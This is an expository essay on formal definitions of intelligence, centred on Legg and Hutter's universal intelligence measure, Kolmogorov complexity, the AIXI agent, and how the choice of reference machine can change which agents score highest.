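# Intelligence as optimisation power across environments, with a charge for resources

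## What a formal definition of intelligence has to specify

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a formal definition of intelligence is a mathematical rule that assigns a number to any system that acts, whether a person, a chess program or an idealised machine that nobody could build. Many such rules treat intelligence as a kind of optimisation, so a system scores highly if it can steer events in many different settings toward outcomes that rank well by some goal. Researchers use these definitions to compare learning algorithms in theory and to design tests for machines. Many arguments about superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people, also rely on versions of this idea. A recurring dispute is whether a definition should take into account the resources a system uses. Two systems may achieve the same results while one uses a million times more computation, and it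 is not obvious that they should receive the same score.

Much of this work starts from the definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The computer scientists Legg and Hutter condensed it from some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, which they gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Among these, Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, while the AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. But most of the definitions describe intelligence as a property of an agent interacting with an environment, connect it with success at some objective, and make it depend on adapting when the objective or the environment changes. *On the universal definition of intelligence*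 (2026) still discusses Legg and Hutter's definition, alongside a later one by the AI researcher Pei Wang.

The definition does not mention reasoning, memory or knowledge. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) explain that they leave these out because they take intelligence to be the effect of such capacities. An agent that got the same results through faculties no human has would be equally intelligent. They accept that a gigantic table of precomputed answers would also count as intelligent if it performed well enough.

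### The loop of action, observation and reward

To make the sentence mathematical, Legg and Hutter borrow a framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The agent and the environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. Both are defined by their behaviour, whatever their internal workings. An agent, or policy, is a rule that maps the history of observations, rewards and actions to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment is a rule that maps the history to probabilities for the next observation and reward.

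The environment sets the agent's goal through the rewards it gives, so the scheme does not specify the goal separately. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester cannot assume that an arbitrary machine understands instructions, just as a trainer cannot assume that a dog does.

Their example is the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong one wins nothing, and the game repeats with new coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average. A player who guesses at random earns about 33 cents.

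If the coins are biased, the best policy may change. Once each coin lands heads more than two times in three, "2" becomes the better guess. A player cannot know this at the start, but one who keeps count will notice and switch. A player who always guesses "1" does as well as anyone when the coins are fair, so a second environment is needed to tell the two players apart.

### Four choices before there is a number

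The loop produces a stream of rewards in one environment. Turning those rewards into a single score for the agent requires four decisions: what counts as success, which environments to include and how to weight them, what baseline to compare the success with, and whether to penalise resource use.

Success is less obvious than it sounds, because rewards arrive over time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on when one looks. The usual remedy is to discount, multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks with its distance in the future, but a discount of 0.95 per cycle makes everything beyond about 20 cycles nearly irrelevant,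 and no particular rate suits every task. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is then simply the total reward it can expect there. The preference between soon and late has not gone away, though. It now sits in the environments, each of which has its own schedule of payments. (The Two Coins Game with a dollar at stake forever would break the rule; its prizes would have to shrink from round to round.)

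The choice of environments can reverse a ranking of agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played at world-champion level, but if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would need reprogramming. A "wide range" of environments therefore has to include more than chess, and Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, averages an agent's value over all of them and gives simpler environments more weight. This requires a measure of simplicity, and most of the technical material below is needed to define one.

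A formal definition also has to specify a baseline. An IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter think this unsuitable for machines, since some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population would change with every advance in technology. They want an absolute scale. But a raw total of rewards is hard to interpret, because some environments give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. These environments raise every agent's score by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but means that a doubled score does not indicate doubled ability. In the Two Coins Game, the 50 cents is informative only when compared with the random guesser's 33 cents. One alternative, the idea behind "optimisation power", is to measure what share of all possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, with a smaller share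 meaning more power.

The 70 definitions disagree openly about resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time, and Wang defines it as a system's ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter call such clauses "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the clause adds nothing if physics limits every agent anyway, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The first half of this argument seems weaker than the second, because agents can face different limits, and a score that ignores resources cannot distinguish a better method from a bigger machine. Legg and Hutter do think efficiency, measured as intelligence achieved per unit of computation, is worth studying, but they don't call it intelligence.

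### Programs, bits and complexity

A definition of intelligence that covers "every environment that a computer could simulate" has to define a computer. The standard definition is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. *Turing Machines* (De Mol, 2018) presents it as a simple abstract device for investigating the limits of what can be computed. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a machine with an endless tape of cells, a head and a finite list of rules. Each cell holds a 0, a 1 or a blank, and the head scans one cell at a time. At each step the machine looks up the rule for its current internal state and the scanned symbol, writes a symbol or moves the head one cell, and passes to the next state. If no rule applies, it halts.

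A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, halts with the right output. Every other general model of computation that people have devised, from Python to Conway's Game of Life, yields exactly the same set of functions. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can read a description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, and simulate it step by step. The description and input together make up a program, and ordinary computers are universal machines apart from their finite memory. Legg and Hutter measure the length of programs on one fixed universal machine, which they call the reference machine.

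Program length is measured in bits. A bit is one binary digit, 0 or 1. Each further bit doubles the number of possible strings, so n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Singling out one possibility among N therefore takes log₂ N bits, where log₂ N, the base-two logarithm, is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to N. For example, picking one of eight possibilities takes 3 bits, and picking one of a trillion takes just under 40.

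The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Legg and Hutter illustrate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, with a string of a trillion zeros. A program can print it with a short loop and the number one trillion, which takes about 40 bits to write down. For a trillion random coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly one that contains the whole string and prints it.

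The "almost certainly" follows from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program prints at most one string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the fraction of strings that can be shortened by more than c bits is therefore below 2⁻ᶜ. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can dominate K for short ones.

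An environment's complexity is likewise the length of the shortest program that describes it, and for the Two Coins Game that program is short. The program cannot predict the random coin tosses, but Legg and Hutter require only that it compute their probabilities.

No program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints x. Running all programs in order of length and stopping at the first that prints x would fail because some programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a program that reads the text of any program and does the opposite of what that program would do with its own text, halting if it would run forever and running forever if it would halt. Given its own text, this new program would halt if and only if it ran forever, so no such procedure can exist.

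Bédard sets out a second argument, which rules out every method of computing K, not only the obvious one. Suppose some program M computes K. For any number B, we could then write a program that uses M to search the strings in order for the first with complexity above B, and prints it. This program consists of M, a few fixed instructions, and about 2 log₂ B bits to record B. If M and the instructions take 10,000 bits and B is a million, the total is about 10,040 bits. But by construction, no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string, so M cannot exist.

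*A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) notes that K(x) can still be approximated from above. One can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and whenever one prints x and halts, its length is an upper bound on K(x). The bound falls as shorter programs print x and halt, and it eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Grünwald and Vitányi add that this procedure is far too slow to use, and that in practice people instead compress x with an ordinary file compressor such as gzip and measure the length of the output.

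### A definition is not a test

The definition of universal intelligence uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is uncomputable, so no procedure can calculate the exact universal intelligence of every agent. Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition, not a test, and defend this distinction by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, meaning that no program can compress it by much. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so people run statistical tests, which can miss patterns. For example, the digits of π occur about as often as they would in a random sequence, but a short program can print as many of them as one likes.

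If randomness were defined as passing a particular set of tests, anyone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them, and it would be random by definition. The psychologist Edwin Boring's definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests measure has the same flaw. Under it, a bundle of special-purpose routines for IQ questions would count as intelligent even if it could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests of it.

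I think the comparison establishes that an uncomputable definition can be useful, but it does not show that theirs is the right one.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence rests on four choices that a reasonable person could make differently, and a clean result is not evidence that they chose correctly. The definition of randomness has stronger support, because several independent lines of mathematics lead to the same set of sequences.

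The choice about resources is the least settled, partly because a charge for computation can apply to the environment or to the agent. K counts only the length of a program, so an environment with a short description counts as simple even if simulating one step of it would take longer than the age of the universe. A definition can charge for that computation by giving less weight to environments that are slow to run, as the speed prior does. It can also charge the agent for the computation it uses to choose its actions. In the Two Coins Game, the first charge applies to tossing the coins and paying out, and the second applies to deciding what to guess.

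## Legg and Hutter's measure: average success over all computable environments

Universal intelligence combines an agent's results in infinitely many environments into one number, which Legg and Hutter write with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, E is the set of environments considered, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. The formula multiplies the agent's expected total reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit of K(μ), then adds up the products. It has no term for the computation the agent uses.

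### A cap in place of a discount

Legg and Hutter cap total reward at 1 because any fixed discount rate limits how far ahead an agent looks, and some task will always require looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also consider a discount factor that falls with the square of the cycle number, which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, much as a forty-year-old seldom plans more than forty years ahead. They prefer the cap because it is simpler, and they call environments that respect it reward-summable.

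The Two Coins Game, for example, could stay within the cap by offering a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A player who always guesses one head then has a value of 0.5, and a random guesser has a value of 1/3. But a player who needs ten rounds to discover that the coins are biased has less than a thousandth of the total reward left to win. If round k offers 1/(k(k + 1)) instead, the rewards still add up to 1, but about 9% of the total remains after ten rounds. The two versions are separate environments with separate weights, and slow learners lose much more in the first.

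Critics object that the real world does not cap anyone's rewards. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching a hot stove. A more accurate model would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment, and that system would cap the rewards. They make this system part of the environment for convenience, and keep it out of the agent because the agent could then award itself the maximum reward forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and drops rewards altogether, so environments produce only observations and a utility function ranks whole histories.

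### Why only computable environments

Legg and Hutter admit an environment to E only if some program can compute its probabilities, as one can for the Two Coins Game. Without this restriction, E could contain every rule that assigns probabilities to observations and rewards. There are uncountably many such rules, so most have no finite description and can't be run on a computer. Most would also have no structure for an agent to learn.

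If the physical universe is not computable, this rule excludes the real world. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense. Quantum computers solve some problems faster, but an ordinary computer could compute the same things given enough time. Even if physicists did find an uncomputable process, a computable approximation would still be very accurate in a wide range of situations, so an agent with a high score would probably continue to do well. This seems a fair answer to the worry that E leaves something out. But E also contains vast numbers of environments that nobody will ever meet, and only the weights can address that problem.

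### Occam's razor and the twenty banknotes

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward its use. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next value is 58. The examiner marks 58 as wrong only because its rule is more complicated.

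The razor can be turned into numbers by feeding the reference machine random coin flips as its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves its chance. The machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) notes that the weights then cannot add up to more than 1. Υ cannot exceed 1 either, and it can be thought of, roughly, as the reward an agent should expect if coin flips chose its environment in this way.

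A game with banknotes illustrates how an agent should apply the razor. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, he gets the note. If he says no, the questioner keeps it. After twelve rounds any sensible player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who does. An exceptionally dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive by luck. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the choice most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

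The sensible player, who says yes in round 13, also does better on average when the games are weighted. For twelve rounds the deadly game looks the same as a harmless one in which yes always wins the note. A program for the deadly game needs the harmless game's rules plus an exception. If the exception takes 10 more bits, the harmless game has 1,024 times the weight. Saying yes in round 13 gains one note in the harmless game and loses the seven remaining notes in the deadly game, because death counts in this measure only as the end of reward. The weighted gain is therefore 1,024, against a weighted loss of 7.

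The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but they don't accept the razor as a guide to which environments matter. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones, and they add that people differ enormously in what they call simple. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of the vagueness about simplicity, apart from the choice of reference machine, but it is harder to justify the assumption that simpler environments are more likely.

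The best reply is probably a theorem of Ray Solomonoff's, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* sets out. It concerns a predictor that weights all computable hypotheses about a sequence of bits by their simplicity. For any computable process μ that generates the sequence, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to no more than about 0.35 · K(μ), plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, so the predictor eventually learns any computable process, however complicated. The razor can therefore be good policy for a learner even if the world is not simple. The theorem supports using the razor to make predictions, but it does not follow that a measure of intelligence has to weight its test environments in the same way. Legg and Hutter connect the two by arguing that the measure should reward agents for using the razor correctly, but someone who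 doubts the razor has no reason to accept that.

### Complexity is not difficulty

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate relations between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing it takes a long program, but an agent that does nothing performs perfectly in it. They suggest that an environment is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. The weights are not based on difficulty in this sense because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that have no effect on reward.

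The opposite case, an environment that is simple but difficult, is surprisingly hard to find. Go has short rules and is hard for people to play well, but a program that plays it perfectly by searching every possible continuation is also short. Go is therefore easy when difficulty is measured by program length, and hard only when the search time is counted.

A toy version of Υ with three environments shows how steeply the weights fall. If the environments have complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others gets about 0.001. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets 0.5 × (0.125 + 0.03125 + 0.00098), or about 0.079, eighty times as much.

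A drawback of Υ is that its "wide range of environments" means mainly the simplest ones. In the same example, an agent that scores 1 in the 3-bit environment and fails in the other two gets 0.125 and beats the generalist. If the generalist learned to play the 10-bit environment perfectly, it would gain only 0.0005. A great achievement in a complicated environment may therefore change Υ only many decimal places down.

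### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter test the formula against intuition by ranking some simple agents. They rank an agent that acts at random lowest, because it collects reward where doing so takes no skill but never exploits a pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low, because it can only play chess. Its value in the chess environment is high, but that environment has little weight. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to write down, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score.

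Legg and Hutter rank what they call the basic agent above both. For each observation, it keeps a table of the actions it has tried and statistics on the rewards that followed. It takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It can learn some regularity in a great many environments.

The basic agent fails, however, in an environment where the only actions are up and down, the observations are blank, and the reward in cycle k is 2⁻ᵏ if the latest action differs from the one before. The best policy is to alternate, which the basic agent cannot learn because its table does not record its previous action. The next agent, two-back, can learn this policy because it keeps statistics for each combination of the last two actions, observations and rewards.

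Two-back also has a weakness, because it considers only the next reward. Suppose an agent is at a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k gives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing in cycle k gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next cycle and receives 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Two-back will rest, apart from its occasional random moves. Resting forever gives a total reward of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3. The two-forward agent chooses the action with the highest estimated total reward over the next two cycles, so it climbs.

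The results in these two environments follow directly from how the agents work, but the ranking by Υ depends on infinite sums that nobody has calculated. Legg and Hutter argue that each agent generalises the one below it and so "in general" has the higher value. This is plausible, but the ranking does not hold in every environment. Two-back has a larger table to fill, so it can learn more slowly than the basic agent where the simpler table is enough.

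The alternating environment reverses even the lowest comparison, between the basic agent and the random agent. If the basic agent breaks ties at random, it behaves exactly like the random agent until its first reward. It then settles on the action that was just rewarded, but repeating that action earns nothing. From then on it can expect about 7% of the remaining reward, compared with 50% for the random agent, and overall it earns about 28% less.

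Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such reversals are unavoidable. For any two policies that at some point respond differently to the same history, they construct a computable environment that replays this history, then gives maximum reward forever if the agent makes the first policy's choice and no reward otherwise. Swapping the policies' roles gives an environment that favours the second. Therefore, no policy does at least as well as a different one in every environment and better in some, and even a very poor policy beats a very good one in some environment.

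This theorem means that the ranking depends entirely on the weights. A standard first step in decision theory, described by Dominitz and Manski, is to eliminate any option that never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one possible state of the world. Across all computable environments, that step eliminates no agent. Two-forward is more intelligent than the random agent because the environments in which it wins have a greater total weight than those in which it loses.

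Legg and Hutter concede that, for more complex agents, it is usually hard to tell which scores higher. They do not know how humans would rank. They think people should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well as people or better.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

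The top of the scale is easier to identify than the middle, because the sum over environments collapses into a single environment. The expected reward in a mixture of environments is the weighted average of the expected rewards in its parts. As Leike and Hutter write it, with w(μ) for the weight of μ and ξ (xi) for the mixture of all environments in those proportions:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ)

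The most intelligent agent is therefore the one with the highest expected reward in ξ. It knows how probable each environment is, but not which one it is in. Hutter introduced this agent in 2000 and named it AIXI.

In each cycle, AIXI first updates the weight it gives each environment. After a history h, the weight of environment μ is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) multiplied by the probability that μ would have produced the observations and rewards in h, given the actions AIXI took. Environments that contradict h get zero weight. AIXI then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses to calculate the expected total reward of each available action, assuming it chooses as well as possible at every later step. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

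Suppose AIXI is playing the Two Coins Game and has only two candidate environments, one with fair coins and one with coins that each land heads 80% of the time. The biased version takes 3 more bits to describe, so fair coins start with 8 times the weight and AIXI guesses one head. Then two heads come up. Biased coins do this 64% of the time and fair ones 25%, so the odds in favour of fair coins fall from 8 to about 3, and AIXI keeps guessing one head. If two heads come up again, the odds fall to about 1.2. Guessing two heads now has about a 43% chance of winning, against 42% for one head, so AIXI switches, although it still gives fair coins the higher probability.

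In this game, the guesses do not affect what the player learns. Where actions do affect what is learned, AIXI has no separate drive to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores implicitly, because an action that reduces uncertainty gets a higher expected value if the knowledge should be useful later. Once AIXI is sufficiently sure of its environment, it stops exploring.

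AIXI's definition requires a best policy to exist, but the cap on total reward does not guarantee one. Consider an environment with a button that gives a reward only once, of 1 − 1/k if the agent first presses it in cycle k. Total reward never exceeds 1, so the environment belongs to E. Yet it has no best policy, because waiting one more cycle always gives a larger reward and waiting forever gives none. Leike and Hutter ensure that a best policy exists by going back to a discount. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough.

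Nobody can build AIXI, because K is uncomputable, and the planning would be infeasible even if K were computable. But Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to its score. With discounting, rewards far in the future hardly count, so an agent with a table of AIXI's first k actions for every possible history does almost as well if k is large enough. They prove that such a table exists but give no way to compute it. Practical approximations are much more modest. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

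### What AIXI's optimality does and does not guarantee

No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI, but this is almost true by definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising, since Υ is the value in the mixture that AIXI maximises. Hutter first constructed an ordering of agents to reflect AIXI's equations, and Legg and Hutter later derived Υ from that ordering. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence.

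An agent can also have the best average without doing best in every environment. In the banknote game, with weights like those above, AIXI says yes in round 13 and the questioner shoots it.

Even with unlimited time, AIXI cannot learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that it learns to do so in any environment where this is possible for a general agent, but the theorem they relied on covers only classes of environments in which a single agent can learn to do as well as possible everywhere. Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments is not one of these. Traps are an obvious reason. One environment may give reward forever if the agent's first action is left and never if it is right, while another does the opposite. No agent can start well in both, and it cannot recover from a wrong first action.

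AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it need not learn what rewards other policies would have brought. If it judges that trying an unfamiliar action would lose more reward than it is likely to gain, it doesn't try the action and never finds out whether it was wrong. Laurent Orseau showed that this is why AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments, even in the long run. How badly it fails depends partly on the reference machine.

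Several researchers have tried to repair this by making the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. But BayesExp has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap where its actions no longer make any difference, because every action is then optimal. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion of optimality would be.

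*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that the value of another agent, AIQI, eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best achievable, both in each environment of the class under study and in their mixture. This makes AIQI an approximation to AIXI, but we can infer little from this long-run guarantee about AIQI's losses before it reaches that margin.

### How researchers regard the definition in 2026

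Joseph Chen's January 2026 review, *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges six families of definitions by their match to the ordinary concept, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. It groups Legg and Hutter's definition with Wang's, as views of intelligence as adaptation to environments. Chen considers this family simple and among the closest to a consensus. However, the evidence of consensus is a survey in which 56% of experts endorsed Wang's definition, which makes scarce resources part of intelligence, as Legg and Hutter refuse to do.

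Chen's main complaints are that the family is too broad, that it undervalues planning and that nobody can test it. Tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and some viruses infect hosts of several species, but few people would call either intelligent. These examples count against the word "adaptation" more than against Υ. A tardigrade's hardiness would earn it very little reward across computable environments, and Υ ranks it low without having to call it intelligent. The complaint about planning doesn't apply to the formula, because V counts all future reward, and an agent that does not look ahead does badly on the playground slide. The objection about testing does apply, because nobody can try every environment and any finite selection introduces a bias. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

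*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a deeper assumption in adding up weighted values, that success in one environment is comparable with success in another. Someone who thinks there are several distinct kinds of intelligence would reject the sum whatever its weights.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure as a reference scale for the path from artificial general intelligence, roughly the level of a median human, to a superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. AIXI is at the far end of the scale. The researchers stress that this use is "not literal", and they do not calculate any system's score. The scale lets them treat intelligence as a matter of degree without setting exact thresholds.

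They also warn against comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without data, so its counterpart is the language model's architecture and training procedure. A fair comparison with a trained model requires first giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to do better only as the set broadens toward all computable tasks.

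Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average success over all computable environments may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in our world. Restricting the average to tasks that matter to people would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A less drastic option is to keep every environment but give more weight to those tasks, for instance by choosing a different reference machine.

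## Which environments count, and how much

Changing the reference machine changes the weight of every environment, so it can also change which of two agents scores higher. Researchers in algorithmic information theory, which uses program length to measure information, usually regard the choice of machine as harmless because of the invariance theorem. That theorem holds for K, but it does very little to limit how much Υ depends on the machine.

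### The invariance theorem

As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states the theorem, for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that every string x satisfies

K₁(x) − c ≤ K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c

where K₁ and K₂ are the complexities measured on the first and second machine. The proof is short. Because the second machine is universal, some program q makes it imitate the first. If we put q in front of the first machine's shortest program for x, the second machine prints x, so K₂(x) is at most K₁(x) plus the length of q. Swapping the machines gives the other inequality. The interpreter q is the same for every x, which is why c is a constant.

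If x has a complexity of a billion bits and c is 10,000 bits, changing machines alters K by at most one part in 100,000. The choice of machine matters little for prediction for a similar reason. Leike and Hutter point out that a new machine adds only a fixed amount to the limit on a predictor's errors, however long the sequence runs.

The constant never becomes negligible in Υ, because a change of c bits in K multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 2^c, however large K is. Suppose agent A earns the full reward in a game that takes 3 bits to describe and nothing in a game that takes 10, while agent B does the reverse. Counting only these two games, A scores 1/8 and B about 0.001. On a second machine, the first game takes 13 bits and the second takes 3. A constant of c = 10 allows both changes, but now A scores about 0.0001 and B scores 1/8. Interpreters for real programming languages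 are thousands of bits long, so the theorem permits far larger swings.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in the field usually prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Claims that one agent is more intelligent than another rarely meet that standard.

### Machines built to order

Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the weights are easy to rig. One can turn any ordinary machine into a new one that favours a chosen environment, say chess. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs chess. If a program begins with 21 zeros, the new machine runs the rest of it as the old machine would. If it begins with between 1 and 20 zeros followed by a 1, it never halts. The new machine is still universal, since it can run every old program with 21 zeros added to the front. But chess has a weight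 of 1/2, and all the other environments together weigh less than a millionth. Deep Blue would score close to 1/2 on this machine, and no agent that plays chess noticeably worse could overtake it.

Leike and Hutter's theorem about reversals implies that, for any two different agents, each beats the other in some environment. We can therefore rank either agent higher by using Hibbard's method to give half the total weight to an environment where it wins.

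The weights matter to AIXI in a second way, because AIXI also uses them as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. Leike and Hutter exploit this to build a reference machine on which AIXI hardly explores at all. They pick any computable policy, for example one that always does nothing. They then define an environment ν (nu) that behaves exactly like ξ, the ordinary mixture of all environments, for as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. At the first departure from the policy, ν pays nothing ever again, an outcome they call hell. The new mixture is

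ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment keeps some weight in ξ′, so it is still a proper universal mixture. They call the weighting a dogmatic prior.

With ε at 0.01, AIXI starts about 99% confident that it is in ν. No observation can lower that confidence while it obeys the policy, because ν and ξ make identical predictions until it first disobeys. The expected reward for disobeying is below 0.01, even if ξ would give the maximum reward for it. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so. For example, if the policy is to do nothing and this yields 0.05, AIXI keeps doing nothing even if some untried action would yield 0.9.

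A bad choice of weights can make AIXI fail even at simple tasks. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the weights are chosen so that AIXI follows a policy that gets one bit in three right. AIXI will then do worse than someone tossing a coin. With a row of slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine that pays something. The same construction works against other agents that learn by updating a weighted mixture of environments, if someone can reweight the mixture freely.

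On any one machine, the highest score is below 1 and the lowest is above 0, because some environments give every agent no reward and others give every agent the maximum. A version of AIXI that minimises reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter proved that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score a policy achieves, including AIXI's and the lowest. Since a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, an AIXI built on the wrong machine can score almost as low as the version that minimises reward.

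We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine that sets the measure's weights. Suppose the new machine gives a weight of 1 − ε to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most ε, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. For every computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy comes within ε of the top score.

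Some machines don't produce a continuous scale. If a heaven-or-hell environment has 99.9% of the weight, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. The same is true of Υ, so a score can be interpreted only if the machine is specified.

### Do simple machines agree?

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, measured, for instance, by its number of internal states and tape symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and thought the order of simple agents such as basic and two-back was also not very sensitive to the choice among natural machines.

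The theorems above do not refute this, because they rely on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. But it is hard to find a rule that excludes such machines. A rule requiring short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and a standard one can still admit a dogmatic machine. The dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. The interpreter in the other direction has to contain a description of the standard machine, the policy and ε, so a dogma as simple as "do nothing" adds little to its length. The rule also requires someone to have already chosen the standard machine.

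Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a starting machine. As Leike and Hutter describe his attempt, he imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones. He looked for a stable distribution over these machines, but no such distribution exists.

The invariance theorem gives only a weak guarantee for Υ. If programs for one machine need at most c extra bits on another, an agent's score on the second machine is at least 2^(−c) times its score on the first. Even with an interpreter of only 10 bits, a score of 0.9 on the first machine guarantees only about 0.0009 on the second.

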